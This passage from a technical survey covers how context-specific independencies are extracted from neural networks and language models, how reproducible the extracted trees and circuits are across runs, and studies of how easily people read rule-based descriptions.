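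Nguyen applied the idea to children's stories and Wikipedia articles. A rule in this study keeps, drops or ignores each of up to seven preceding tokens, then predicts whatever followed matching passages in the training data. For "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed the whole phrase. A rule that drops "tired" looks up what followed "the dog", and a rule that ignores it looks up what followed "the", any one token, and "dog". The last two rules skip a recent token, which a variable-order Markov chain cannot do.

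For each prediction, Nguyen compared the model's output with every available rule and picked the closest one. The table shows how often the chosen rule and the model have the same most probable token, and the average total variation distance between their predicted distributions. The stories model has 160 million parameters, and the Wikipedia model has 1.4 billion.

| Available rules | Stories: same top token | Stories: distance | Wikipedia: same top token | Wikipedia: distance |
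|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: longest ending found in the training data | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |
| Any ending of up to seven tokens | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
| Also dropping tokens | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% | 0.440 |
| Also ignoring tokens | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |

Nguyen's main figures of 79% and 68% come from choosing the rule by the largest difference in any token's probability. The figures barely depend on model size. For stories models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass through the data, the top tokens matched in 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.2% of cases.

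Only the first row shows how well a rule predicts the model's output without seeing it first. In the other rows, the rule is chosen using the output it is supposed to describe, and with hundreds of possible rules, some will be close by chance. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. They are like candidate leaves of a tree CPT without the tests that lead to them.

However, chance does not explain all of the match. Nguyen trained five models on the same data in different orders and found that contexts on which the five agreed also tended to have a closely matching rule, even when the context was rare in the training data. During training, the model first moved closer to rules with short contexts and later away from them, while it kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens.

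The rules use only statistics of the training data, so they leave out anything a model infers from its context, and Zhou and colleagues' transformers do make such inferences. Nguyen also studied small models trained on simple text, and expects more capable ones to go well beyond matching tokens.

### Rules read from attention

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, instead of from its training data. They use sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, a feature might be active after "If … then".

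Within each attention head, Friedman and colleagues look for pairs of an earlier token and a current token that increase a feature's activation. Each pair gives a skip-gram rule, such as "a Canadian city, followed somewhere later by 'speaks', promotes 'English'". In later layers, the rules pair features instead of tokens. For every feature, the method starts with 10,000 pairs and ranks them by the size of their weights or by the effect of removing them.

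About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well, although later layers needed more rules and had worse results. Describing a feature well here means correctly predicting whether it is active, not predicting the next token, so the result does not measure what share of the model's predictions the rules cover.

The test may also overstate how well the rules work. For each feature, it used the 100 passages with the highest activation and 100 random passages with none, leaving out weak activations. Suppose a rule detects 90% of the active cases and wrongly fires on 10% of the inactive ones. In a balanced test, 90% of the rule's positive predictions are right. If the feature is active on only 1% of tokens in ordinary text, only about 8% are.

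Other tokens can switch off a skip-gram rule. One feature in GPT-2 is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but not if "twitter" has appeared earlier. Suppose that before the head normalises its attention, "://" has a weight of 10, "twitter" has 30 and the other tokens together have 10. Suppose also that "://" contributes 1 to the feature, "twitter" contributes −0.5 and the rest contribute nothing. The weighted sum is then 10/20 = 0.5 without "twitter" and 10/50 − 0.5 × 30/50 = −0.1 with it. The feature's activation function turns the negative sum into 0.

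Friedman and colleagues call these absence rules. Their estimates of the share of features with such interfering tokens range from over a quarter to a majority. For the features they examined, 5 to 25% of the passages that contained a skip-gram also contained the interfering feature. To check that this feature lowers the activation, they added one to four copies of an interfering word to the start of passages, and the activation fell further with each copy.

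An absence rule makes a context much harder to state. The condition "the text contains '://' and then 'com'" fixes two tokens, but adding "and 'twitter' appears nowhere earlier" constrains every earlier position. Counting rules, where a feature depends on how often a word like "games" has occurred, are like the m-of-n tests that TREPAN uses. Absence rules and counting rules both give contexts in the broad sense.

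A third approach derives a graph from attention. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, test for independence between the tokens of one input by computing partial correlations between their representations in the deepest attention layer. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after accounting for other variables. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.4, and their correlations with token 3 are 0.8 and 0.5. The numerator of their partial correlation given token 3 is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so token 3 accounts for the whole association and the graph has no edge between tokens 1 and 2.

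Existing algorithms for finding causal graphs then use these tests to build a graph for that input. Rohekar and colleagues used these graphs to explain the outcomes of models that classify sentiment and recommend items. The method tests for independence explicitly, unlike thresholding attention weights in world models. But it tests independence between the representations of two input tokens in one text. It does not measure whether changing one of the tokens would change the model's prediction, so it has no match rate comparable to Nguyen's.

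### A neuron for German text

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. One neuron in layer 3 is active on German text and appears to set the context for some later neurons. These later neurons recognise common German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) and promote the right continuation, but only when the German neuron is active. The tokens of such a trigram therefore have no effect through these neurons in English text.

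Quirke and colleagues tested this by ablating the German neuron (fixing it at its average activation on English text) and measuring how much worse the model predicted German. In the trained model, the loss on German text rose by over 10%. Part of this increase was direct, because the neuron itself promotes common German tokens. On 189 selected trigrams, the loss more than doubled, mainly because the ablation affected the later neurons.

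The model first learned these trigrams without relying on the German neuron. The neuron and the ability to predict the trigrams both appeared around checkpoint 10, but ablating the neuron made almost no difference to predictions of the trigrams before checkpoint 30. Its effect on German text overall grew from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100, while the trigram predictions barely improved. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the trigrams' dependence on the German neuron stops unrelated text from partly activating the trigram neurons, but they do not test this.

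Two checkpoints can therefore make similar predictions on these trigrams while computing them differently. A method that only compares outputs on ordinary German text would probably miss the change, because the difference appears only when someone intervenes on the neuron. Ablation is also limited, because without intervention the neuron is rarely, if ever, at its English level on German text.

The size of the effect also depends on the choice of trigrams. Quirke and colleagues looked for ones where ablation had a large indirect effect and say that this cherry-picks them, so the result does not apply to German trigrams in general. The label "German" is also imprecise. At checkpoint 30, the neuron separated German from English with an F₁ score of 0.97, but that comparison does not show how it responds to other languages, such as Dutch.

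### When a rule about tokens is a CSI

A rule such as Nguyen's would be a CSI of the model if, whenever the tokens it keeps are present, the other tokens did not affect the model's next-token distribution. As with surrogate trees fitted to labels, agreement between the rule and the model on the top token is much weaker evidence of a CSI. For example, in one of Nguyen's test stories, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb". The closest rule keeps a full stop, ignores one token and keeps "loved to", and both the rule and the model predict "play".

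Suppose the model gives "play" a probability of 0.40 and "climb" 0.30 after "Roxy loved to", but "play" 0.40 and "sit" 0.30 after "Grandpa loved to", with the remaining 0.30 distributed identically. A rule that ignores the name and gives "play" 0.40 and "climb" and "sit" 0.15 each has the right top token in both cases, and its distance from the model is 0.15 in each. But changing the name changes the model's distribution by 0.30, so the name is relevant. A rule that ignores a token averages over the words that can appear in that position, which hides such differences.

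If two texts are both within a distance d of the same rule, the model's predictions for them differ by at most 2d. A small enough d would therefore establish an approximate CSI if it held for every text the rule matches. Nguyen's average distance of 0.274 on the stories is too large, because predictions for two texts at that distance from a rule could differ by up to 0.548. The average also includes cases with different closest rules, so it does not measure how well any one rule holds across the texts it matches.

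Whether a local rule holds depends on the texts used for testing as well as the distance. All these studies measure coverage on ordinary text, so their results are averages that can hide rare exceptions such as "twitter" in a passage with a web address. In a model that follows instructions, a first sentence such as "Reply only in French" can change the prediction after almost any later phrase, and models can also answer differently when the same statements are reordered. No rule about the last seven tokens could then be a CSI over all possible texts, although it might hold approximately over a stated collection, such as children's stories.

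We can test that narrower claim by keeping the rule's tokens fixed, drawing the rest of the text from the collection and comparing the model's distributions. If 300 random texts all stay within the chosen tolerance of a reference distribution, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of texts are exceptions, as with the sampled input combinations earlier. Nguyen's procedure doesn't run this test because it picks a new rule for every prediction. Friedman and colleagues ran a version of the test on their features by adding interfering words to the start of passages, and the skip-gram rules failed.

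## Whether repeated extraction gives the same structure

An extracted context is hard to trust if running the same procedure again gives a different one. Results can differ between runs because the analyst queries the same network with a new artificial sample of inputs, retrains the network from different random starting weights, or trains it on new data. Querying the network on more inputs reduces only the variation that comes from the artificial sample, because retraining and new data change the network itself.

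### Different trees, same independencies

Repeated extraction can give different trees even when the underlying independencies are the same. Suppose X has two binary parents, A and B, and P(X = 1) is 0.9 if both are 1 and 0.2 otherwise, the same pattern as in Poole and Zhang's example of overlapping contexts. Then B is irrelevant to X when A = 0, and A is irrelevant to X when B = 0. A tree that tests A first shows only the first independence, and a tree that tests B first shows only the second.

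If A and B are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, neither is the better first test. A greedy learner then picks whichever looks slightly better in its sample, and a larger sample does not help because the two are equally good. The tree that tests A first does not directly show that A makes no difference when B = 0, but this is easy to infer because the leaves for "A = 0" and "A = 1 and B = 0" both hold 0.2.

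*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) uses nearly the same example, in which the outcome is the product of two fair coin flips, to show that equivalent trees can give very different variable importance. A common measure of a variable's importance is how much testing it reduces the Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which X = 1 with probability p. By that measure, the variable tested first accounts for one third of the total reduction and the other for two thirds, so swapping the tests reverses the ranking of A and B.

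Such pairs also occur among trees learned from real data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists the Rashomon set, which is every sparse tree whose score is close to the best one. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* ran TreeFARMS on four data sets and rewrote each tree's decisions as an "or" of "and" conditions, so that equivalent trees could be matched. A substantial number of the trees had identical decision logic, so counting distinct trees overstates how much repeated extractions disagree. For tree CPTs, we would also have to compare the distributions in the leaves, since two trees can make the same decisions with different probabilities.

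### Testing each split

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, tried to make the surrogate tree itself reproducible when the teacher is fixed. The teacher in their experiments is a random forest rather than a neural network, but growing the tree requires only the teacher's predictions. They create artificial inputs by adding random noise to training cases. At each node, the method estimates the probability that each rival split would rank above the chosen one in a new artificial sample. It draws more inputs until the sum of these probabilities falls below a limit or the sample reaches a cap.

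In one simulation, a forest was trained on 1,000 cases with five features, and a five-layer tree was extracted from it 100 times with each of three caps on inputs per node (10,000, 100,000 and a million). All 100 trees had the same structure only with the cap of a million. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases, and raising the cap barely changed this. Fidelity is therefore a poor indicator of whether another extraction would give the same structure.

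They also applied the method to a depression screening questionnaire with 88 questions, answered by 836 people. With up to 500,000 artificial inputs per split, 86 of 100 repetitions gave the same tree. That tree uses at most five questions per person and keeps 90% consistency. The large samples are probably necessary because many questions make almost equally good splits.

### How many inputs separate two trees

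Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole trees instead of single splits, which also lets them use students other than trees. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many artificial samples, label them with the teacher and fit one candidate tree to each.
2. Group the candidates by structure. Two trees have the same structure if they test the same feature at every node, even if their split points differ.
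3. Draw a new sample of n inputs, keep the candidate with the lowest average loss in each group, and call the best of these the winner.
4. For each rival, estimate the probability that another sample of this size would rank it above the winner.
5. Stop if these probabilities add up to less than α, here 0.05. Otherwise increase n and start again, up to a cap.

The probability in step 4 comes from a short calculation. Let d be the rival's average loss minus the winner's, measured on n inputs, and let σ be the standard deviation of the difference for a single input. By the central limit theorem, d varies between samples with variance σ²/n. A new sample would give another value, d*, with the same variance, so the difference d* − d has variance 2σ²/n. Given the observed d, we therefore predict that

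d* is approximately normal with mean d and variance 2σ²/n.

The ranking reverses if d* is below 0, which has probability P(Z > √n · d / (√2 · σ)) for a standard normal Z. To keep this below α, the quantity √n · d / (√2 · σ) must exceed Z_α, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Solving for the sample size gives

n′ > 2 Z_α² σ² / d².

Suppose d = 0.001 and σ = 0.1. With α = 0.05, Z_α is 1.645, and n′ must be about 54,000. With only 1,000 inputs, the probability of a reversal between the two trees would be 41%. Halving d quadruples the required number of inputs to about 216,000. More rivals also raise it, because their reversal probabilities must sum to no more than α. With 50 rivals, all at the original d, each probability must stay below 0.001, which takes about 191,000 inputs.

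The formula has no finite answer when d = 0, as for the two trees over A and B. The procedure then runs to its cap, even though the trees agree on every input and it does not matter which one the procedure returns.

### Breast cancer and mammography

Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested the procedure on two medical data sets. They trained one random forest on each, kept it fixed and repeated the extraction 100 times with different random seeds. Each extraction started with 1,000 artificial inputs and could use at most 100,000. They extracted trees of depth 3, falling rule lists (ordered "if … else if" rules with the highest risks at the top) and short formulas that combine features by addition and multiplication. The table shows how many repetitions gave the most common structure.

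| Data set | Student model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% |
| Mammographic mass | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammographic mass | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammographic mass | Formula | 66% | 83% |

The 11% figure means that someone who extracted only one breast cancer tree from 1,000 artificial inputs would probably have reported a structure that about nine out of ten repetitions did not reproduce.

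For the mammography trees, part of the variation is harmless. The most common tree without the procedure (44%) tests for an irregular shape and then for a circumscribed margin. Another (18%) runs these two tests in the reverse order. Both trees use the same final test in each of the four resulting groups, and all the features involved are binary, so they sort patients into the same eight groups, like the two trees over A and B. Two more trees (20% and 9%) form a pair in the same way, and differ from the first pair only in the age band used in one final test. If trees that produce the same groups count as the same, 62% of the repetitions agreed, and 91% gave one of two nearly identical divisions.

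The rule lists differ in a more important way. Without the procedure, the most common list had "ill-defined margin and age 60 or over" as its first rule and irregular shape as its second. With fitted probabilities, such a list gives a malignancy risk of 90.20% if the first rule applies and 82.46% if only the shape rule does, so margin and age matter for patients with an irregular shape. With the procedure, 94% of the lists had irregular shape as the first rule, which makes margin and age irrelevant for these patients. Unlike the two trees over A and B, the two lists cannot both be exactly right, although their difference would go undetected at a tolerance of 0.1.

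The breast cancer trees again show the problem of correlated inputs. The most common tree tests the worst radius at the root and the worst perimeter at both nodes below it, and other trees start with the perimeter. Radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of cell nuclei, so each nearly determines the others. The 94% figure also does not account for split points, so trees counted as the same may define contexts with different boundaries.

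The procedure stopped helping when the breast cancer trees had a maximum depth of 7. A full tree of depth 3 has 7 tests, so 30 features allow about 2 × 10¹⁰ structures, even without counting split points. A full tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and about 4 × 10¹⁸⁷ possible structures, many with almost the same loss, and the required sample becomes too large to compute. Much of the lower part of a detailed tree may therefore change from run to run.

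Stability also depends on how the inputs are drawn. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker drew each feature independently, trees of depth 3 became more stable, because unusual combinations of feature values make it easier to tell candidates apart. As with TREPAN's generated inputs, those combinations may never occur in practice.

A stable tree may also be unfaithful to the forest. A tree with a single leaf, for example, would have the same structure in every repetition but give every input the same prediction. The loss in these experiments compares a tree's probabilities with the forest's yes-or-no labels, so even a stable tree that matches those labels may miss differences in the forest's probabilities, as surrogate trees fitted to labels did earlier.

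### Retraining from another random start

Zhou, Xu and Hooker control only what they call Monte Carlo variability and leave variation in the teacher itself for later work. For neural networks, that includes variation from the random starting weights. Shi and colleagues compiled two digit-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed and had similar accuracy, but one diagram was over six times the size of the other.

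Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this variation on a larger scale. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries its internal state forward. For each of three tasks, they trained 400 recurrent networks with 20 to 50 hidden units. In one task, the network receives a "ready" pulse, then a "set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must wait for the same interval again before producing a "go" pulse.

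Some networks learned separate internal paths for the two waiting periods, while others used one path for both, counting down from the longest delay and jumping back to an earlier point when the "set" pulse arrived. Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a small graph of its internal states and transitions. Only a few graphs appeared for each task, and four of them covered 93% of the 400 networks on the interval task.

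These differences did not show in the outputs on the training range, but they appeared when the researchers delayed the "set" pulse beyond 50 steps. A network that counted down on a shared path could produce its "go" pulse before the "set" pulse had arrived. An extraction would give the same description of both types of network unless it also tested these longer intervals. Architecture also mattered, since the type of solution most common among networks with gated units (GRUs) did not appear in any of the 400 ordinary networks.

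In a context-dependent task, a cue changes which input matters. None of the three tasks is of this kind, but Turner and colleagues also examined one that is, for which earlier work had found one universal solution. The networks' responses to unfamiliar inputs varied considerably, but only in degree. Turner and colleagues suspect that tasks requiring an informative output at every step leave less room for different solutions, but they do not know why some tasks allow several solutions.

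### One context, two sets of weights

Networks can solve the same context-dependent task with different internal solutions. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) reviews results for networks with one hidden layer that receive two features, A and B, and a context cue. The network must output feature A in context A and feature B in context B. A perfect solution has two CSIs, because the output does not depend on feature B in context A or on feature A in context B.

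The size of the starting weights determines how the network represents these independencies. If the output weights start large, training mainly changes them and leaves the input weights near their random starting values, so each hidden unit responds to a mixture of both features. If the output weights start small, training also changes the input weights, and the units specialise. The primary study, *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, compared weight scales of 3.0 and 0.01. At the smaller scale, hidden activity in each context mostly encoded the relevant feature, whereas at the larger scale it mostly reflected the structure of the inputs.

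In both solutions, some units are active only in context A, and their output weights correlate with their input weights for feature A. To illustrate how the mixed solution makes feature B irrelevant, suppose four ReLU units are active in context A and the context cue adds 5 to each unit's input.

| Unit | Weight from A | Weight from B | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
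| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

While all four units are active, the effects of B on the mixed network's hidden units cancel, as with the two units described earlier, so the output is 4A. Replacing every weight from B with 0 gives a specialised network with the same output.

The cancellation fails for large values of B. With A = 1, the mixed network outputs 4 when B is between −4 and 4. If B is 6 or more, units 2 and 4 switch off and the output falls to 2, while the specialised network still outputs 4. If B stayed between −4 and 4 in training, the two networks have the same CSI on the training support but differ outside it, so whether retraining changes the extracted context depends on the inputs used for the test.

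Some features of a solution can stay the same when a network is retrained, while others change. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), one group of units stayed relatively independent across training runs, while other parts of the network converged to different structures. Repeating the training is the only way to tell which features persist, so the paper recommends several independent runs.

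*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can attribute the same prediction to contradictory causes. To address this, it fixes the terms of the explanation before training, so that every run uses the same library of concepts, the same baseline for an absent concept and the same rule for adding up contributions. This makes explanations from different runs comparable, but two runs can still assign different contributions to the same concept.

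### New training data

A network retrained on a new sample may learn real differences that it missed before, or fit different noise. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker address part of this variation with a rule for when to stop splitting. At each leaf, they check whether the forest's predictions differ by more than we would expect from drawing another training set. If they do not, further splits would probably describe noise.

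This is close to a test for a CSI, because it checks whether the forest's prediction, averaged over many possible training sets, is constant within the leaf. One simulation had one real split and a lot of noise, with forests trained on 500 data sets of 1,000 cases each. The rule allowed the real split in all but three of the resulting trees and never allowed any other split.

The rule relies on a statistical result about how a forest's predictions vary between training sets, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker know of few such results for other models. The rule also judges the leaves of a tree extracted from a single forest, and they did not test whether another training set would lead to a different tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention retraining the teacher on resampled data, but warn that this may take too much computation and give unreliable estimates of the teacher's uncertainty.

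### Whether a fixed network has one explanation

Even with a fixed network and unlimited inputs, more than one explanation may be valid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which includes variation across seeds and data sets, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Larger samples can reduce sampling error but cannot remove non-identifiability.

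Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units, they found 85 perfect circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. On average, they could assign logic gates to a circuit's units in 535.8 ways consistent with the units' activations.

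Working in the other direction, they took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. A place counted as a match if changing its activations had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment on networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none could be read as logic gates in exactly one way. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, though the decrease levelled off after four gates.

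These explanations differ on how the network works, but all 85 circuits give the same outputs and therefore have the same CSIs. The CSIs of a fixed network's outputs are unique, given an exact definition and a stated set of inputs. This uniqueness is lost if we allow a tolerance, because different groupings can then be equally acceptable, as in Poole's example with C and D. It also does not extend to dependencies read from inside the network, such as those from attention weights.

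Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which several explanations can be equally good, because an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. However, people tend to expect a single explanation, and conflicting ones leave them unsure what they have understood. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in the experiments. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker argue that a tree's structure has to be reproducible if the tree is supposed to tell us something about the model. A tree that replaces the model, as the five-question screening test could, explains its own predictions even if chance partly determined its structure.

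The analyst's choices can change the extracted structure more than the sample does. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would write compatible documentation under the EU's AI Act. Mahale extracted circuits from GPT-2 small for one task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, while varying seven settings taken from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

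Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 gave a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the next most common to late layers. Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and ignoring size in the statements, reduced it to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, which suggests that the extracted circuits carry some information.

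Fixing the random seed, which here determines the sample of sentences, lowered the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. The kind of variation that the stability test controls therefore contributed almost nothing to the disagreement in this study. The result covers one model and one task, and the figures depend on the rule that turns circuits into statements. Surrogate trees have similar settings, including the maximum depth, the loss function and the way of drawing artificial inputs. Zhou, Xu and Hooker held all of these fixed across the 100 repetitions behind each figure in their main comparison.

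## Whether people can read the result

The main reason to turn a network's contexts into trees or rules is that people should be able to read them. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that many researchers support this claim only with their own impression that a result makes sense. The claim needs to be tested with readers.

Whether people can read a description depends on the number of contexts, the length of each one, whether the variables mean anything to the reader, and whether the reader can use the description to predict the network's output or spot an error. A description can do well on one of these and badly on another. The three white pixels that fixed the answer of Shi and colleagues' digit network are a very short context, but a single pixel means little to anyone. "The network's output is at most T" is also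 a short, valid context, but a reader learns nothing about the parents from it.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, describes two tests. Simulatability is a person's ability to work out the model's output for a given input. "What if" explainability is the ability to work out how the output would change if the input changed. The survey also describes the runtime operation count, the number of operations a person must do in their head to follow the model. For the tree over U, V and W, this is at most three comparisons, and 1.75 on average if all combinations are equally likely. One path through Frosst and Hinton's soft tree for digits needs 6,272 multiplications, so nobody could follow it by hand, even though the model is a decision tree.

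### One table in six forms

The table for U, V and W has three distinct columns, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Here it is in six forms:

| Form | The same table in that form |
|---|---|
| Tree | Test U. If it is false, test V. If V is false too, test W. The four leaves hold 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. |
| Decision graph | The same tests, with the two 0.4 leaves merged |
| Rule list | If U, 0.9. Otherwise, if W and not V, 0.7. Otherwise 0.4. |
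| Logical formula | 0.9 if U; 0.7 if not U and not V and W; 0.4 if not U and (V or not W) |
| Labelled graph | Edges from U, V and W to X. Label on V's edge: "U true, any W" and "U false, W false". Label on W's edge: "U true, any V" and "U false, V true". |
| Output thresholds | 0.9 if the network's output is above 0.8; 0.7 if it is between 0.55 and 0.8; 0.4 if it is below 0.55 |

A reader should be able to find the three independencies described earlier: V and W are irrelevant when U is true, W is irrelevant when U is false and V is true, and V is irrelevant when U and W are both false.

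The tree shows only the first two independencies. In the decision graph, we can find the third by setting W to false and following both branches of V to the same leaf. The rule list is the shortest form, but its last rule has no condition, so we have to work out when the other two don't apply. The formula for 0.4 shows both independencies that hold when U is false, because either "V" or "not W" makes the bracket true. The thresholds don't show any of the three independencies.

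*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) introduced labelled graphs. The label on an edge from a parent to a child lists the combinations of the other parents' values for which that parent makes no difference to the child. In our table, V makes no difference for three of the four combinations of U and W, so the label on its edge lists those three. The edge from U has no label because U always matters. The graph shows all three independencies at once, but we need a separate table for the probabilities.

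Pensar and colleagues designed the labels as a compromise between trees and decision graphs. Trees cannot express some sets of independencies compactly, while decision graphs can merge any leaves, even those of a parity table. The researchers argue that this freedom to merge makes decision graphs harder to interpret in terms of independence.

The labels work well in the main example. A guard watches people approach a building and notes each person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, so gender affects badge-wearing only among workers. An ordinary graph needs 11 free parameters and cannot show that gender makes no difference for spies and visitors. Adding the label "spy, visitor" to the edge from gender to badge shows this and reduces the number of parameters to nine.

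Labels can also mislead if they are incomplete. If we delete the combination "U true, W false" from V's label, V appears to matter in that case. But W is still irrelevant whenever U is true, and V is irrelevant when U and W are both true, so we can get from any of the four columns with U true to any other without changing the probability. The deleted independence still follows from the others, but a reader would have to derive it. Pensar and colleagues call a labelled graph maximal if no label omits an independence that the others imply, so we can read every independence of this kind directly from a maximal graph's labels.

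The labels get longer with more parents. With ten binary parents, each of the ten edges can have a label with up to 511 combinations, while the full table has only 1,024 columns. Wildcards such as "any W" shorten the labels when the independencies are simple.

Rabel and colleagues write that labelled graphs "are hard to read" compared with a separate, simpler graph for each value of one chosen context variable. This is their impression and they did not test it, though it fits the example with U as the chosen variable. The graph for U = true has no edges into X, so it is very easy to read. The graph for U = false has edges into X from both V and W, but does not show that each is sometimes irrelevant. The simpler graphs are easier to read partly because they contain less information.

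Rabel and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks. If we draw a dense network as a graph, every unit has an edge to every unit in the next layer, so the graph is uninformative. If we restrict the inputs to pictures of cats, many activation functions are nearly constant, and the graph for that context loses many of its edges. They observe this but do not develop it into a method.

### What slows readers down

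The best-known comparison of trees, tables and rules is a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, readers did better with decision tables than with binary trees, ordinary rules or oblique rules (which combine several variables in one test) in accuracy, response time, confidence and ease of use. Those readers were working on credit scoring. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables in games, so the best form may depend on the task. They also cite a comparison in which people described decision boundaries faster and more accurately with unordered sets of rules than with ordered lists.

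Comparisons like these can show which of two forms is better but rarely why. Lage and colleagues therefore used one form, the decision set, an unordered collection of "if … then" lines, and varied its complexity. Participants read about the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. Each line paired a condition, such as the weather and the alien's mood, with suitable kinds of food or drug. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to resemble the output of a learning algorithm.

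Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation, they chose a food or drug that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether changing one input would affect whether the recommendation was right. Three experiments varied the number and length of the lines, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions appeared. Each experiment ran once with food and once with medicine.

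The table shows the estimated effect of each change on response time, in seconds. It counts only correct answers.

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (the sets had 2, 5 or 10) | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in the "then" part of each line | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept (1, 3 or 5) | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in the lines instead of defined by name | −7.9 | −13.0 |
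| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation, first experiment | +13.7 | +21.0 |

New concepts slowed readers more than any other kind of complexity. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effects of line count and length were statistically significant in only one of the two domains, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Readers were faster when the text spelled out a concept each time than when it defined a name once and reused it. Lage and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that separate definitions may make a description harder to scan.

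This matters for extraction because several methods shorten their descriptions by creating new concepts. An SDD branches on whole formulas, TREPAN's tests count conditions, and the learned prototypes of Hwang and colleagues put inputs in numbered groups. Such a description may be short but slow to read. The experiments used only new concepts, so they may overstate the problem for concepts readers already know, such as "fever".

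The type of question had a significant effect on accuracy, but none of the changes to the decision sets did. In the experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. A CSI answers a counterfactual question, whether changing one input makes a difference. Readers might therefore do better if a description listed independencies explicitly, as labelled graphs do, than if they had to work them out, but Lage and colleagues did not test this.

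The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. The results therefore apply to people who could already use a decision set.

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found a similar pattern when they changed how rules were displayed. Some design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read the rules but hardly affected how accurately they did so.

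*RuleMatrix* (2018) is closer to the extraction problem because its rules describe a neural network. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units and predicted diabetes, and the extracted list had 20 rules with one to three conditions each. Nine people used an interactive display of the rules to complete 12 tasks in an average of 14 minutes and 43 seconds, or about 74 seconds per task. A task that involved comparing several rules and features took extra time. With so few people, these times are only a rough guide, but they suggest that even 20 short rules are quite slow to work with.

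The most recent study, *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), compared four forms of a rule for loans and for online fraud. One was a pruned monomial, a short formula that multiplies features together, and the others simplified it into a directional rule and point-based rules. Participants were asked to identify how a given condition on a feature affected the prediction, and between 92% and 100% of responses were correct for every form. The test was probably too easy to reveal differences between the forms, but participants rated all the simplified rules as easier to understand than the monomial.

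They disagreed about which form they would use:

| Background | Directional rule | Point-based rules | Pruned monomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and risk | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| AI and machine learning research | 18% | 72% | 10% |

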